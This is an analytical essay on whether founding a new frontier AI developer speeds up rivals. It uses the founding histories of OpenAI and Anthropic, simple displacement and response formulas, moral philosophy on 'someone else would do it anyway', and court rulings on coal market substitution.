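# Does a new frontier AI developer speed up its rivals? Counterfactual reasoning about entry and competition

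## Frontier developers, entry and the comparison of two histories

A frontier AI developer is a company or laboratory that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of its time. Few organisations have fitted that description, because training such a model takes scarce researchers, huge numbers of specialised chips and the money to pay for both. New ones still appear, and some of their founders have thought the technology dangerous. A common defence of founding or joining one is that somebody would build the technology anyway, as Sam Altman argued in a 2015 email to Elon Musk before the two helped found OpenAI. On this view, an additional careful developer does little harm and may do some good.

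How much a new developer speeds up AI development depends partly on how much of its work others would have done without it, and on how far its presence makes rivals move sooner or spend more. A founder can be right that others would have done the work anyway and still make it happen sooner by competing with them.

"The most capable level of its time" is a moving standard, and lawmakers have preferred a fixed one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a guide to that state's law on frontier AI, explains that a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computational operations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. A fixed number suits a statute but is a poor guide to competition. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that matched OpenAI's performance, as Quartz recounts,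 and put its training cost at under $6 million. At the chip prices of the time, that sum would have paid for a few per cent of 10^26 operations. Even if the true cost was several times higher, DeepSeek fell below California's threshold, yet it was plainly a new competitor to OpenAI.

Entry means either the founding of a new frontier developer or an existing organisation's decision to start competing at the frontier.

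| Developer | Founded | Founders and setting |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, in London; Google bought it in 2014 |
| OpenAI | December 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others, in San Francisco; at first a nonprofit |
| Anthropic | January 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues from OpenAI, in San Francisco |
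| xAI | March 2023 | Elon Musk, in the United States |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | Liang Wenfeng, in Hangzhou, with money from his hedge fund High-Flyer |

A founding date is only a rough date of entry. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), an interview from the company's second year, Dario Amodei said Anthropic aimed to build models reasonably close to the state of the art, but none far bigger than other organisations were building. Two years later Anthropic released Claude 3, which TIME described as by some measures the most capable AI system then available to the public. The entries also depend on one another. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Musk helped to found OpenAI before he founded xAI, so without OpenAI the two later companies probably would not exist, at least in the form they took.

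### Removing one act

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some act had not taken place. To assess one, an analyst compares the actual history with a history that is identical up to the act but then continues without it under the same outside conditions. The effect of the act is the difference between the two histories. Comparing the world before and after the act is often misleading, because other things change too. AI developers spent far more in 2024 than in 2020, but chips had improved and investors had seen what large models could do, and much of that would have happened even with one developer fewer.

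Nobody can observe the history without the act, so anyone estimating the act's effect has to describe that history. Removing the act is not enough. They also have to specify where the people, money and chips that went into it would have gone instead, because the size of the effect depends on that.

Anthropic is a good case because its founders have talked about the alternatives. In late 2020 Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president for research, resigned with six senior colleagues. They founded Anthropic early the next year, and seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them. The resignations and the founding were separate acts, and the counterfactual history depends on which one an analyst removes.

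Without the resignation, the founders stay at OpenAI. In a conversation among the co-founders that Anthropic published, one recalled not wanting to leave and not knowing whether more AI labs were good for the world. The group had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and on the scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with more data and computing power. They would presumably have continued that work at OpenAI. Much of what Anthropic later did at the frontier would then have happened there, possibly sooner, since nobody would have had to rebuild the tools they left behind. It is less clear that they would have stayed for good, and perhaps they would have left a year later. A person who spoke with Dario Amodei at the time told TIME that Amodei distrusted Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president. In an interview at Stanford that McDowell (2026)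 published, Daniela Amodei recalled that it felt easier to build what the group wanted in a new company than in the old one.

If the founders had still resigned from OpenAI but not started Anthropic, they might have left the field. This is plausible for some of them: one had been a physics professor for about six years, and another had thought about returning to public health before joining OpenAI. Frontier development would then have lost their labour but kept most of the other inputs. Many of the engineers Anthropic hired would have had offers from other AI companies, and the cloud companies would have rented their chips to other customers.

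The founders could also have started a research institute that trained no frontier models. The reluctant co-founder argued for a long time for a nonprofit doing only safety research, but gave way, by the same account, when the group confronted its practical constraints. Paul Christiano did take this route. According to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he has since joined, he led OpenAI's alignment research, work on making AI systems behave as their creators intend, from 2017 to 2021. He left at around the same time as Anthropic's founders and set up the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research and develops tests for dangerous capabilities. He told TIME he mainly wanted to return to theory, but also saw value in having people outside the companies whom nobody would see as being on the companies' side.

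If the founders were right about what the research needs, such an institute could have done only some of Anthropic's safety research. Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that models of different sizes have different safety problems. She gave the example of larger models that keep defending a false answer where smaller ones ramble. Work on problems like that requires large models. Her brother added that universities could do other safety research that doesn't need large models, including part of interpretability, which tries to see what happens inside a model. The institute would have done that research, but the rest would have happened later or not at all. OpenAI and Google would also have had one fewer commercial competitor.

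The founding of Anthropic added a great deal of frontier development compared with the institute, but much less compared with a history in which the same people stay at OpenAI. Neither comparison is correct in itself. A founder deciding in December 2020 needs to know what she would really have done instead, while somebody judging the company's effect in hindsight has to weigh the alternatives by how likely each was, and reasonable people will weigh them differently. It is a mistake to credit the company with its safety research by assuming the founders would otherwise have left the field, and then dismiss the competition it added by assuming they would have stayed at OpenAI.

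The choice matters for smaller acts too. In the LessWrong post *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, an investor in AI companies answers critics by arguing that prominent founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists fund Anthropic in most alternative histories. This is plausible as a claim about one investor's cheque. But the investor concedes that the criticism is fair under functional decision theory, which says that a person should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. If all such investors had declined, there would have been a larger funding gap, and the argument that others would have filled it would be weaker.

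Once an analyst has fixed the comparison, the effect of an entry can be divided into two parts. The first-order effect is what the entrant adds through its own research and products. The second-order effect is what changes because rivals, investors, staff or governments react to the entrant. A model that Anthropic trains is part of the first-order effect. If a rival rushes out a product in response, or raises an engineer's pay to stop her from leaving for Anthropic, that is part of the second-order effect. The effect of a single product can be divided in the same way. People who worry about second-order effects usually point to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Quartz, Google then declared a "code red" and Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI.

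### Three things that can accelerate

Acceleration means that something happens earlier or at a faster rate, and the word is of little use until the speaker says what that something is. It may be product releases (when the public can use a system), research capability (when some developer can build a system of a given ability, whether or not it sells it), or investment (when and how much people spend on chips, data centres and staff).

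A developer may finish training a model well before releasing it, so release dates can make its research look later than it was. Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022, held it back for further safety testing, and released it in March 2023. In 2026 the company again withheld a finished model from general release, one of its Mythos class, because the model could be used in cyber warfare, as Daniela Amodei explained in the interview that McDowell published.

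Investment tends to come before the research it pays for. According to Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. In net terms, most of the investors' money had not yet paid for any research. Anthropic had also committed to around $450 billion of cloud computing over the following seven to ten years.

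Research capability is the hardest of these to assign a date to, and analysts usually infer it from test scores. Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, cite an estimate based on an index that combines dozens of benchmarks. The best models improved by about 8 points a year on that index until around April 2024, and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The same acceleration might have occurred with one developer fewer, so this change from the earlier trend is not evidence about the effect of entry.

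A newcomer can shift a rival's release by months without moving the research frontier. Suppose a laboratory finishes training a model in January and plans to release it in October, after nine months of testing. A newcomer then announces a similar product for April, so the laboratory cuts its testing short and releases in March, seven months early. Its next, better model has to wait for a data centre that it ordered two years before and that opens the following January. The laboratory finishes training that model in June of that year, whether or not the newcomer exists. Users get the first model seven months sooner, with less testing, but the best model anybody can build is the same in every month of both histories. Total spending is also the same if the newcomer only takes people and chips that other companies would have used.

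If seven months of extra sales persuade the laboratory's investors to pay for a second data centre, the early release has also changed investment, and it may affect research a year or two later. But that is a further causal step, and anyone who asserts it needs evidence beyond the early release itself.

### An accounting of added effort

Simple arithmetic can separate an entrant's direct contribution from its rivals' reaction. Let e be the entrant's effort, in a unit such as researcher-years or chip-hours. The displacement rate, d, is the share of that effort that others would have supplied with the same people, chips and money if the entrant had stayed out. The response rate, r, is the extra effort rivals make because the entrant competes with them, per unit of the entrant's effort. It is negative if they pull back.

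Write B for the effort that other developers make in both histories. With the entrant, the total is B + e + re. Without it, the total is B + de. Subtracting the one from the other gives

net added effort = e(1 − d + r)

If an entrant has e = 100 and d = 0.6, others would have supplied 60 of its 100 units without it, so it adds 40 by itself. If r = 0.3, rivals add 30 more and the net figure is 70. If r = 0.8, they add 80 and the net figure is 120, more than the entrant's own 100 units. If r = −0.5, rivals cut back by 50 and the net figure is −10, so less work gets done in total than if the entrant had stayed out.

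The net figure exceeds the entrant's own effort whenever r is greater than d, and is negative whenever r is less than d − 1. At d = 1, the entrant is completely replaceable, meaning others would have done all the same work as well and as soon. The net figure is then re, so the rivals' reaction still has to be counted.

The value of d depends on the comparison history. For frontier training, d is high if Anthropic's founders would otherwise have stayed at OpenAI, and lower if they would have run an institute. It is easy to confuse d with r in a real company. When the founders left, OpenAI lost their work, but it may also have hired more people because it had a new competitor, and its headcount reflects both effects.

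The formula follows from the definitions and the numbers in the examples are invented, so neither helps to estimate the real values of d and r. Because r covers only rivals, it excludes any new law that a government passes in reaction to an entrant. The formula also counts effort rather than progress, so a team that repeats a competitor's experiment adds to the total even though it may discover nothing. An entrant can have a high d for model training and a low d for safety research, in which case the two need separate calculations. The value of e depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. For Anthropic, capital raised by the middle of 2026 is about fifteen times the net cash it had used by then.

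## The argument that others would have done it anyway

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". It would hire many of the fifty or so best researchers and hold the technology for the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. The exchange became public when Musk sued OpenAI, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it from the court record.

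Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. Musk testified at the 2026 trial that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Altman testified that the founders did not think any one person should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is better than humans across the board (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Both men had a lawsuit to win, so the emails of the time are better evidence of what they thought, and these are consistent with the testimony. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that its winning would be really bad news (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). OpenAI's public announcement (2015) was milder. It said that it was hard to predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that when it did, the world would need a leading institution able to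 put a good outcome for all above its own interest.

Written out in full, the argument for founding such a company has four premises:

1. Someone will build the technology.
2. If I stay out, that changes neither when they build it nor how.
3. An act that changes nothing does no harm.
4. I would do the work better than whoever would take my place.

Altman's email contains the first premise and a version of the last. A founder needs the middle two to argue that her entry does no harm. But the four premises are inconsistent in their strongest form. If people would build the technology the same way without her, she cannot improve how they build it by entering. To be consistent, she has to claim that her entry changes how the technology is built but not when.

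### From "eventually" to "as soon"

Altman asked whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Even a confident answer would have helped him very little in deciding whether to start one more laboratory.

Suppose that without a newcomer there is a 5 per cent chance each year that some developer builds the technology. The chance that nobody has built it after n years is 0.95^n, which shrinks towards zero, so success is certain in the long run, and the average wait is 1/0.05, or 20 years. If the newcomer raises the annual chance to 6.25 per cent, success is still certain, but the average wait falls by four years, to 16. These numbers are invented, but any constant annual chance above zero makes eventual success certain, so that certainty is no evidence about the effect of entry.

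Altman's plan had a further difficulty, because he wanted the newcomer to be first. Suppose Google would finish in 2035 if left alone. If OpenAI enters and Google keeps to its schedule, OpenAI can be first only by finishing before 2035, so the world gets the technology sooner. If the competition makes Google hurry and finish in 2033, OpenAI has to finish before 2033. OpenAI could win without bringing the date forward only if it slowed Google down, for example by hiring people Google needed. A newcomer that never gets ahead may not change the date, but it also hasn't achieved what Altman wanted.

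OpenAI might have slowed Google down, because it was recruiting from a small pool. Greg Brockman, its first chief technology officer, recorded that one member of the founding team had an offer from DeepMind and another had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. But the incumbents were likely to respond. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind was about to make massive counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. This makes it hard to believe that OpenAI's entry changed nothing for Google, though it doesn't establish whether Google's research became slower or faster.

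OpenAI's founders meant to change how people would build the technology. They announced that their researchers would publish their work and that OpenAI would share any patents with the world. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the published emails, warned Musk that this openness was dangerous and might increase the risk. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied to his colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, but that for the time being sharing everything helped with recruitment. Google and everyone else could read what OpenAI published. Without OpenAI, they would have had to find those results elsewhere or do without them.

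The founders could not have known much about dates either. Musk guessed in February 2016 that within two or three years DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a deep mind would probably pass 10 per cent but might not pass 50. In the same email he wrote that he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. This may be good advice for running a company, but it is a bad rule for estimating a counterfactual, because a founder who overestimates her rivals will also overestimate how much they would have done without her.

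### When every developer cites the others

Suppose either of two developers, A and B, could finish a technology in 2030 by itself. If neither tried, a slower outsider would finish it in 2040. When both work on it, each can truthfully say that the other would finish in 2030 anyway. But the argument fails for the two together, because without either of them the technology would arrive ten years later.

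Each firm's claim assumes that the other would have carried on regardless. But B may be developing the technology only because A is, and A only because B is. In that case, if A had stayed out, B would have stayed out too, and the technology would have come in 2040, so A's claim is false. Whether or not B depends on A in this way, an outsider sees two developers racing, each citing the other as the reason. To judge A's claim, the outsider has to learn why B is racing.

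The history is mixed. DeepMind was about five years old when Altman wrote his email, and nobody there was reacting to OpenAI, so OpenAI's founders had not created their own rival. Later entrants were in a different position. In a post answering Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) wrote that Musk left in February 2018 saying that Google and DeepMind needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one inside Tesla. He had helped found OpenAI for much the same purpose. When he started xAI in 2023, his competitors included OpenAI. Anthropic's founders also based part of their argument on the competition that already existed.

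Each new developer made "others would do it anyway" a little truer for the next founder. A fifth developer may add very little to what the first four would do, and so may a sixth. But if each entered because of the ones before, their combined effect can still be large, so small individual effects don't show that the series of entries hardly mattered.

Arguments that cite a foreign government can have a similar problem. In July 2017 Musk forwarded a news report about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In his comment, which OpenAI (2024) later published in a post about the dispute, he said that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed, and that this was maybe another reason to change course. Brockman agreed, and wrote that from 2018 OpenAI's path had to be a for-profit that combined research with hardware. China had its own plans, but Musk was warning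 that it would take OpenAI's work. That could happen only if OpenAI did the work, so the warning was not evidence that others would have done it anyway.

### Whether an act that changes nothing can do harm

Even if a founder is right that staying out would change nothing, many people would hesitate to say that this makes it permissible for her to go ahead. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1970s, mostly using examples involving chemical weapons.

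Bernard Williams described the best-known case in 1973. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and cannot find work, and his wife's job strains the family and its small children. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare (University of Notre Dame, *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*). George opposes such weapons, but the older man replies that the job and the laboratory will remain if he refuses, and that the other candidate has no scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their overall consequences, would tell George to accept. Williams objected that this makes George responsible for what other people do. *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (Pomona College, 2021) summarises him as also arguing that nobody can think like a utilitarian and keep his integrity.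 For Williams, it matters whether George himself does the research.

Jonathan Glover gave the most forceful reply, in a 1975 symposium with M. J. Scott-Taggart called "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He observed that a person who keeps his hands clean in such a case probably leaves other people worse off. Revulsion is not always a good guide either. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his contribution, mentions an atheist who still feels guilty about staying in bed on Sunday because his parents trained him to go to church. The reply seems strong when a worse replacement is certain, as Williams stipulates in George's case.

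A founder has to show that others would have done the work anyway, and her situation differs from George's in two respects. The laboratory has a vacancy whether or not George applies, whereas a founder creates positions that did not exist. George also does good by working with less zeal than the other man would, but a developer that wants to stay at the frontier cannot deliberately work slowly for long. The analogy fits an engineer deciding whether to join an existing company better than it fits a founder.

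Glover discussed a scientist much like George, who takes up weapons research and says, correctly, that somebody else would do it if he did not. Glover rejected the common reply, "What if everyone did that?" As the philosopher David Lyons had argued, a full description of the act has to include the fact that someone equally qualified would step in, and then asking about everyone gives the same answer as asking about one person. So Glover accepted that an act with no bad effects overall is not wrong, but he objected that "someone else will do it" does not establish that there are no such effects. If the scientist refuses, he might be free to do something useful instead. If he accepts, he makes the work a little more respectable among colleagues who value his judgement, and he will look like a hypocrite if he campaigns against it. Glover also described effects that reinforce themselves, which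 he called spirals, such as when a small party loses votes, looks hopeless, and so loses more votes at the next election.

He conceded that for an obscure scientist with a family to feed, the side effects might be too small to matter, but said that somebody like Bertrand Russell could have an enormous effect by acting differently from the rest. The founders of AI companies tend to be more like Russell than the obscure scientist. Musk persuaded his colleagues at OpenAI to announce $1 billion in commitments because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. OpenAI later disclosed that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and somewhat more than $90 million from other donors. But in December 2015, recruits and competitors knew only the announced figure.

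People sometimes say "it makes no difference" when they mean that the difference is too small to notice. Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred plates. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, and the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), but the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each contributor does a nonzero fraction of the noticeable harm. The date a technology arrives is also a matter of degree. If ten developers each bring it forward by five weeks, together they bring it forward by almost a year, though no historian could detect any one developer's five weeks. An election is different because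 another vote doesn't help a candidate who has already won.

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) takes up harder cases, in which one person's act makes no difference even in principle. In one example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. This is overdetermination, in which several causes operate together and each is sufficient, so none is necessary. Two laboratories that make the same discovery in the same month overdetermine it. In another example, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, but Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. This is pre-emption, in which one cause acts first and cuts off another that would have led to the same result, as when a company releases a product that a rival was about to release.

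Parfit held that neither killer, taken alone, harms the victim in the sense that matters morally, because the victim would have been no better off if that killer had acted differently. But he thought it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. He proposed that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. If so, a founder cannot clear herself just by showing that her own entry changed nothing. Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which excludes people who had nothing to do with the deaths, such as Fred Astaire in his example.

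Parfit himself gave the best reply to this in *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft that withdrew the appeal to groups and argued that the expected effects of single acts are enough. If the two gunmen did not know about each other, each had every reason to believe that he was killing someone, which makes his act wrong. If they planned it together, each made it more likely that the other would shoot. For people who act separately but know what others are doing, Parfit pictured outcomes as a landscape in which better results are higher ground. Sometimes they are in a flat valley, where nobody can get higher alone but nobody makes things worse by setting out, so each should set out if there is the slightest chance that enough others will. If they are on a lower peak instead, anyone who sets out alone makes things worse, so each has to predict what the others will do.

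If a founder believes only that others would do the work anyway, that belief gives her no reason to enter, because staying out does no harm and might help if others stay out too. To have a reason, she must also believe that she would do better than whoever would take her place, in which case holding back alone would make things worse. The argument for entering therefore depends mostly on her belief that she would do better, and very little on whether the work is inevitable.

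When a founder is certain that others will go ahead regardless, Parfit's later view leaves little to object to except her motives. Readers who find that unacceptable may prefer his 1984 view. But few founders can be certain. Parfit thought it a serious mistake to ignore small chances when the stakes are high, and pointed out that nobody would want nuclear engineers to disregard every one-in-a-million failure. If a founder is 95 per cent sure that her absence would change nothing, and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it would delay the technology by ten years, the expected delay is six months. She must also count, in the same way, any small chance that her entry would prevent a disaster.

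Timing matters in pre-emption too. Parfit remarked that Y shortened the victim's life by a few minutes, which seemed unimportant compared with the pain Y spared him. If a new AI developer pre-empts a rival, it might act years before the rival would have.

### But-for effects and Shapley shares

A developer's but-for effect is the difference between the histories with and without it. When several developers contribute to one result, their but-for effects may not add up to their combined effect. Suppose again that there are two developers, A and B, and that the technology arrives ten years early because of them. Either might be able to bring this about alone, or they might have to work together, perhaps because A has the chips and B has the method. In both cases, assume that neither changes its behaviour in response to the other.

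| | Either developer suffices | The result takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Years gained if only one takes part | 10 | 0 |
| Years gained if both take part | 10 | 10 |
| But-for effect of each | 0 | 10 |
| Sum of the but-for effects | 0 | 20 |
| Shapley share of each | 5 | 5 |

If either A or B alone is enough to produce the ten years, each has a but-for effect of zero, because removing one leaves the other to produce them. If both are needed, removing either one loses all ten years, so each has a but-for effect of ten years. The individual effects therefore add up to zero in the first case and to twenty years, twice the actual result, in the second.

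The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing a joint result so that the shares always add up to the whole. Each participant's share is the average of what they add on joining, taken over every order in which the participants could have joined. If either of two developers could produce the result alone, the first to join adds ten years and the second adds nothing. If the result requires both, the first adds nothing and the second adds ten years. Each developer comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each averages five years in both cases. A participant who adds nothing in any order gets a share of zero.

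Shapley shares divide credit or blame for something a group has done. A court apportioning damages or a committee splitting a prize might reasonably use them. But a developer can't decide what to do next from its share alone. A's share is five years in both versions, but staying out would change nothing in one and prevent the whole acceleration in the other.

Parfit showed what goes wrong when people make decisions by comparing their shares of the lives saved. A hundred miners are trapped, and four rescuers standing on a platform can raise them. Four people are ready to go. If a fifth joins them, his share is twenty lives, but he could save ten other people by himself. If he compares shares, he joins the group, and those ten people die needlessly. In a second case, only four people are available and the rescue needs them all. Each one's share is twenty-five lives, but one of them could save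 fifty people elsewhere. If he compares shares, he leaves to save the fifty and the hundred miners die, so fifty fewer people survive than if he had stayed. Comparing but-for effects gives the right answer in both cases. The fifth rescuer is much like a researcher who joins a well-staffed laboratory because she would share the credit for its results, when her work would have made more difference somewhere else.

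Each developer's share also depends on which developers are counted. If a third developer could have produced the same result alone, each share falls from a half to a third, even though no developer has behaved any better.

### What it takes to be better than the replacement

A founder who says she would do the work better has to compare herself with whoever would otherwise use the same people, chips and money, and then allow for how rivals react. Good intentions are not enough. Let h be the harm an entrant does per unit of its effort, and H the harm other developers do per unit of theirs. With the displacement rate d and the response rate r, an entrant that makes an effort e adds harm of eh through its own work and reH through its rivals' extra work. Its entry also removes deH, the harm that others would have done with the same inputs. Entry reduces total harm only if

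h/H < d − r

If d = 0.6 and r = 0.3, the entrant reduces total harm only if it does less than 30 per cent as much harm per unit of effort as other developers. A company that does half as much harm as they do would still increase the total. If d = 0.9 and r = 0.1, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. If r equals d, even harmless work would not reduce total harm, so the entrant's work would have to do positive good.

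The formula leaves out ordinary benefits and assumes that harm rises in proportion to effort. It also assumes that an entrant doesn't change how careful its rivals are, but the case for founding Anthropic rests largely on the claim that it would.

Founders also have to compare the replacement with the company they will end up running. In 2015 Altman compared Google with a nonprofit that would publish its research and keep AI out of any one person's hands. In September 2017, during talks about turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to absolute control over AGI. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship, which he had feared DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, would create. They rejected his terms but not the idea of a for-profit, because they had concluded that they would need billions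 of dollars for computing power. OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019, less than four years after Altman's email. It may still have been a better developer than Google, but it was no longer the organisation Altman had proposed.

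## How much of a missing developer's work others would supply

Whether a careful newcomer lowers total harm depends heavily on the displacement rate, d, which is the share of its effort that others would have supplied if it had stayed out. Estimating d for a whole company at once is hard, but tracing the company's inputs is easier. A frontier developer needs chips, researchers, money and ideas. If it had stayed out, others might have used the same chips, researchers and money, and found the same ideas.

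Others may replace only part of an input, or all of it but late. If rivals would have bought 80 of a newcomer's 100 chips, the work of 20 chips is lost without the newcomer. If they would have found the newcomer's best idea two years later, the idea isn't lost for good, but everybody works without it for two years. Any figure for d therefore has to be given for a particular date.

### Chips

An elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when its price changes by 1 per cent. S is the elasticity of chip supply, and D is the size of the elasticity of demand among the other buyers.

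Suppose a company that would have bought x per cent of all chips stays out of the market. At the old price those chips have no buyer, so the price falls. If it falls by p per cent, other buyers take Dp per cent more chips and manufacturers make Sp per cent fewer. The price settles when these changes together make up for the missing purchases:

x = Dp + Sp

So p = x/(S + D). The other buyers' extra purchases are Dp, and dividing them by x gives

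share absorbed by other buyers = D/(S + D)

| If a buyer of 1% of all chips stays out | S = 0.2, D = 0.8 | S = 2, D = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price | 1% | about 0.36% |
| Extra chips other buyers take | 0.8% of the market | about 0.29% |
| Chips manufacturers no longer make | 0.2% of the market | about 0.71% |
| Share absorbed by other buyers | 80% | about 29% |

Both columns could describe the same market at different times. A chip factory takes years to build, so manufacturers can change their output very little in the first months. If output is fixed, S is zero and other buyers, such as the next customers on a waiting list, take all the chips the newcomer would have bought. Over several years, manufacturers respond to weaker orders by building fewer factories, so some of those chips are never made. A founder's claim that rivals would have used her chips anyway may therefore be mostly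 right for her first year but mostly wrong by her fifth.

These elasticities are illustrative, so 29 per cent is not an estimate for AI chips. Demand also becomes more flexible over time, which pushes the share back up. If S and D are both 2, other buyers absorb half.

The formula assumes that the missing company would have bought only a small share of all chips. If it would have bought a fifth, fewer buyers remain to take those chips, and the share that others absorb falls from 80 per cent to about 76. A more important correction is needed because the other buyers include banks, hospitals and film studios. If frontier developers would take only half of the chips that others absorb, d for frontier training falls from 80 per cent to 40.

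### The same argument about coal and oil

Mining companies have long argued that other producers would replace whatever they left in the ground, and judges have had to test the claim. When a coal producer stays out of the market, the price rises, so other producers supply more and customers use less. The other producers replace S/(S + D) of the missing coal, where S is how strongly their supply responds to price and D is how strongly customers' demand does. They replace all of it only if customers ignore the price (D = 0) or if other mines can expand without limit at the same cost.

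In 2010 the US Bureau of Land Management was considering four coal leases in Wyoming that would keep open two mines producing 230 million tons a year, about a fifth of American coal. The Bureau concluded that refusing the leases would not reduce national emissions, because other mines would supply the same amount. Judge Briscoe, writing for a federal appeals court in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), rejected this reasoning. She found that the Bureau had no evidence that other mines could fill so large a gap at a comparable price, and that its assumption of perfect substitution was irrational because it contradicted basic supply and demand. The court nevertheless left the leases in place.

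Briscoe quoted a government forecast that the Bureau had relied on. In one scenario for 2030, coal costs 52 per cent more than expected and Americans use 16 per cent less of it, which implies a D of roughly 0.3. If S were 2, a value chosen only for illustration, other mines would replace 2/2.3, or about 87 per cent, of the missing coal. The leased coal would emit about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, so the 13 per cent not replaced would account for about 50 million tons, before counting emissions from whatever generates the electricity instead. The Bureau could therefore have been nearly right about the share replaced and still have overlooked a very large effect.

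Leaving out one group of customers can reverse the answer. Another federal agency estimated that an Alaskan offshore oil project would lead to about 65 million tons of emissions, and that not drilling would lead to about 90 million, because dirtier oil would come from elsewhere. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt*, Judge Paez (2020) explained that the agency's model held foreign oil consumption fixed whether or not the company drilled. But with less oil on the market, prices would rise and consumers abroad would burn less. The court found the analysis arbitrary and cancelled the project's approval.

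In England, the developer of a planned coal mine at Whitehaven argued that its coal would leave an equal amount of American coal in the ground. According to Mr Justice Holgate's judgment, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *FoE and South Lakeland* (2024), even on figures the developer put forward, emissions would rise if less than 91.5 per cent of the mine's coal replaced American coal. The developer never estimated the actual percentage. Its consultants had reported a growing Asian market for the same American coal, so the displaced coal might go there instead. Holgate held that because the developer had made the claim, it had to produce the evidence. A founder who says her company will displace a worse one has a similar burden. She displaces very little if she hires a rival's engineer and the rival hires somebody else.

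Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case* reproduces the main passages of the 2019 judgment in which Brian Preston refused approval for a coal mine in New South Wales. Preston found it uncertain whether India or Indonesia would open a mine in its place, since they might follow Australia's lead. He added that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical mine elsewhere might cause it too. This second point is a moral objection that would apply even if other mines were certain to replace all of the coal.

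Not all courts have agreed. Fulcher and O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Market Substitution, Climate Change and Coal Royalty Revenue in Queensland and NSW*, report that Queensland's Land Court had until very recently repeatedly accepted the argument "if we don't mine it, someone else will". In 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that courts owe agencies substantial deference on environmental reviews, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). Babst (2025), in *Thus Far, Lower Courts are Honoring the Supreme Court's NEPA Course Correction*, found that lower courts were complying. A rough claim about substitution might therefore survive in an American court today, but the economics that Briscoe relied on has not changed.

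### Researchers

An AI company competes with other employers for researchers, so the formula for chips applies to its hiring. If the company stays out, other employers hire D/(S + D) of the people it would have hired. Training a capable researcher takes years, so S is low at first and most of these people would work for someone else.

A researcher deciding whether to work in the field at all is like the coal mine, because she supplies the labour. If she stays out, other people replace only S/(S + D) of her work. When talent is scarce, with S = 0.2 and D = 0.8 for example, other employers take on 80 per cent of a missing company's staff, but other researchers make up only 20 per cent of a missing researcher's labour.

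In his 2014 paper *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill compared working for a charity with taking a well-paid job in a morally controversial industry and donating much of the salary. If someone turns down either job, another candidate will usually take it and do much the same good or harm. But the other candidate for the well-paid job probably would not donate the salary, so most of the donations would not otherwise have been made. MacAskill concluded that the controversial job can be the better choice.

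The argument works best when the number of jobs is fixed and the candidates are nearly equal. Those conditions fit a bank with hundreds of good applicants better than an AI laboratory. A laboratory that is short of researchers may hire both candidates, or leave a post empty if one declines. If it offers one engineer several times as much as the next, it presumably expects her to achieve more. An engineer who thinks she is worth that salary would find it hard to believe that her replacement would do the work just as well.

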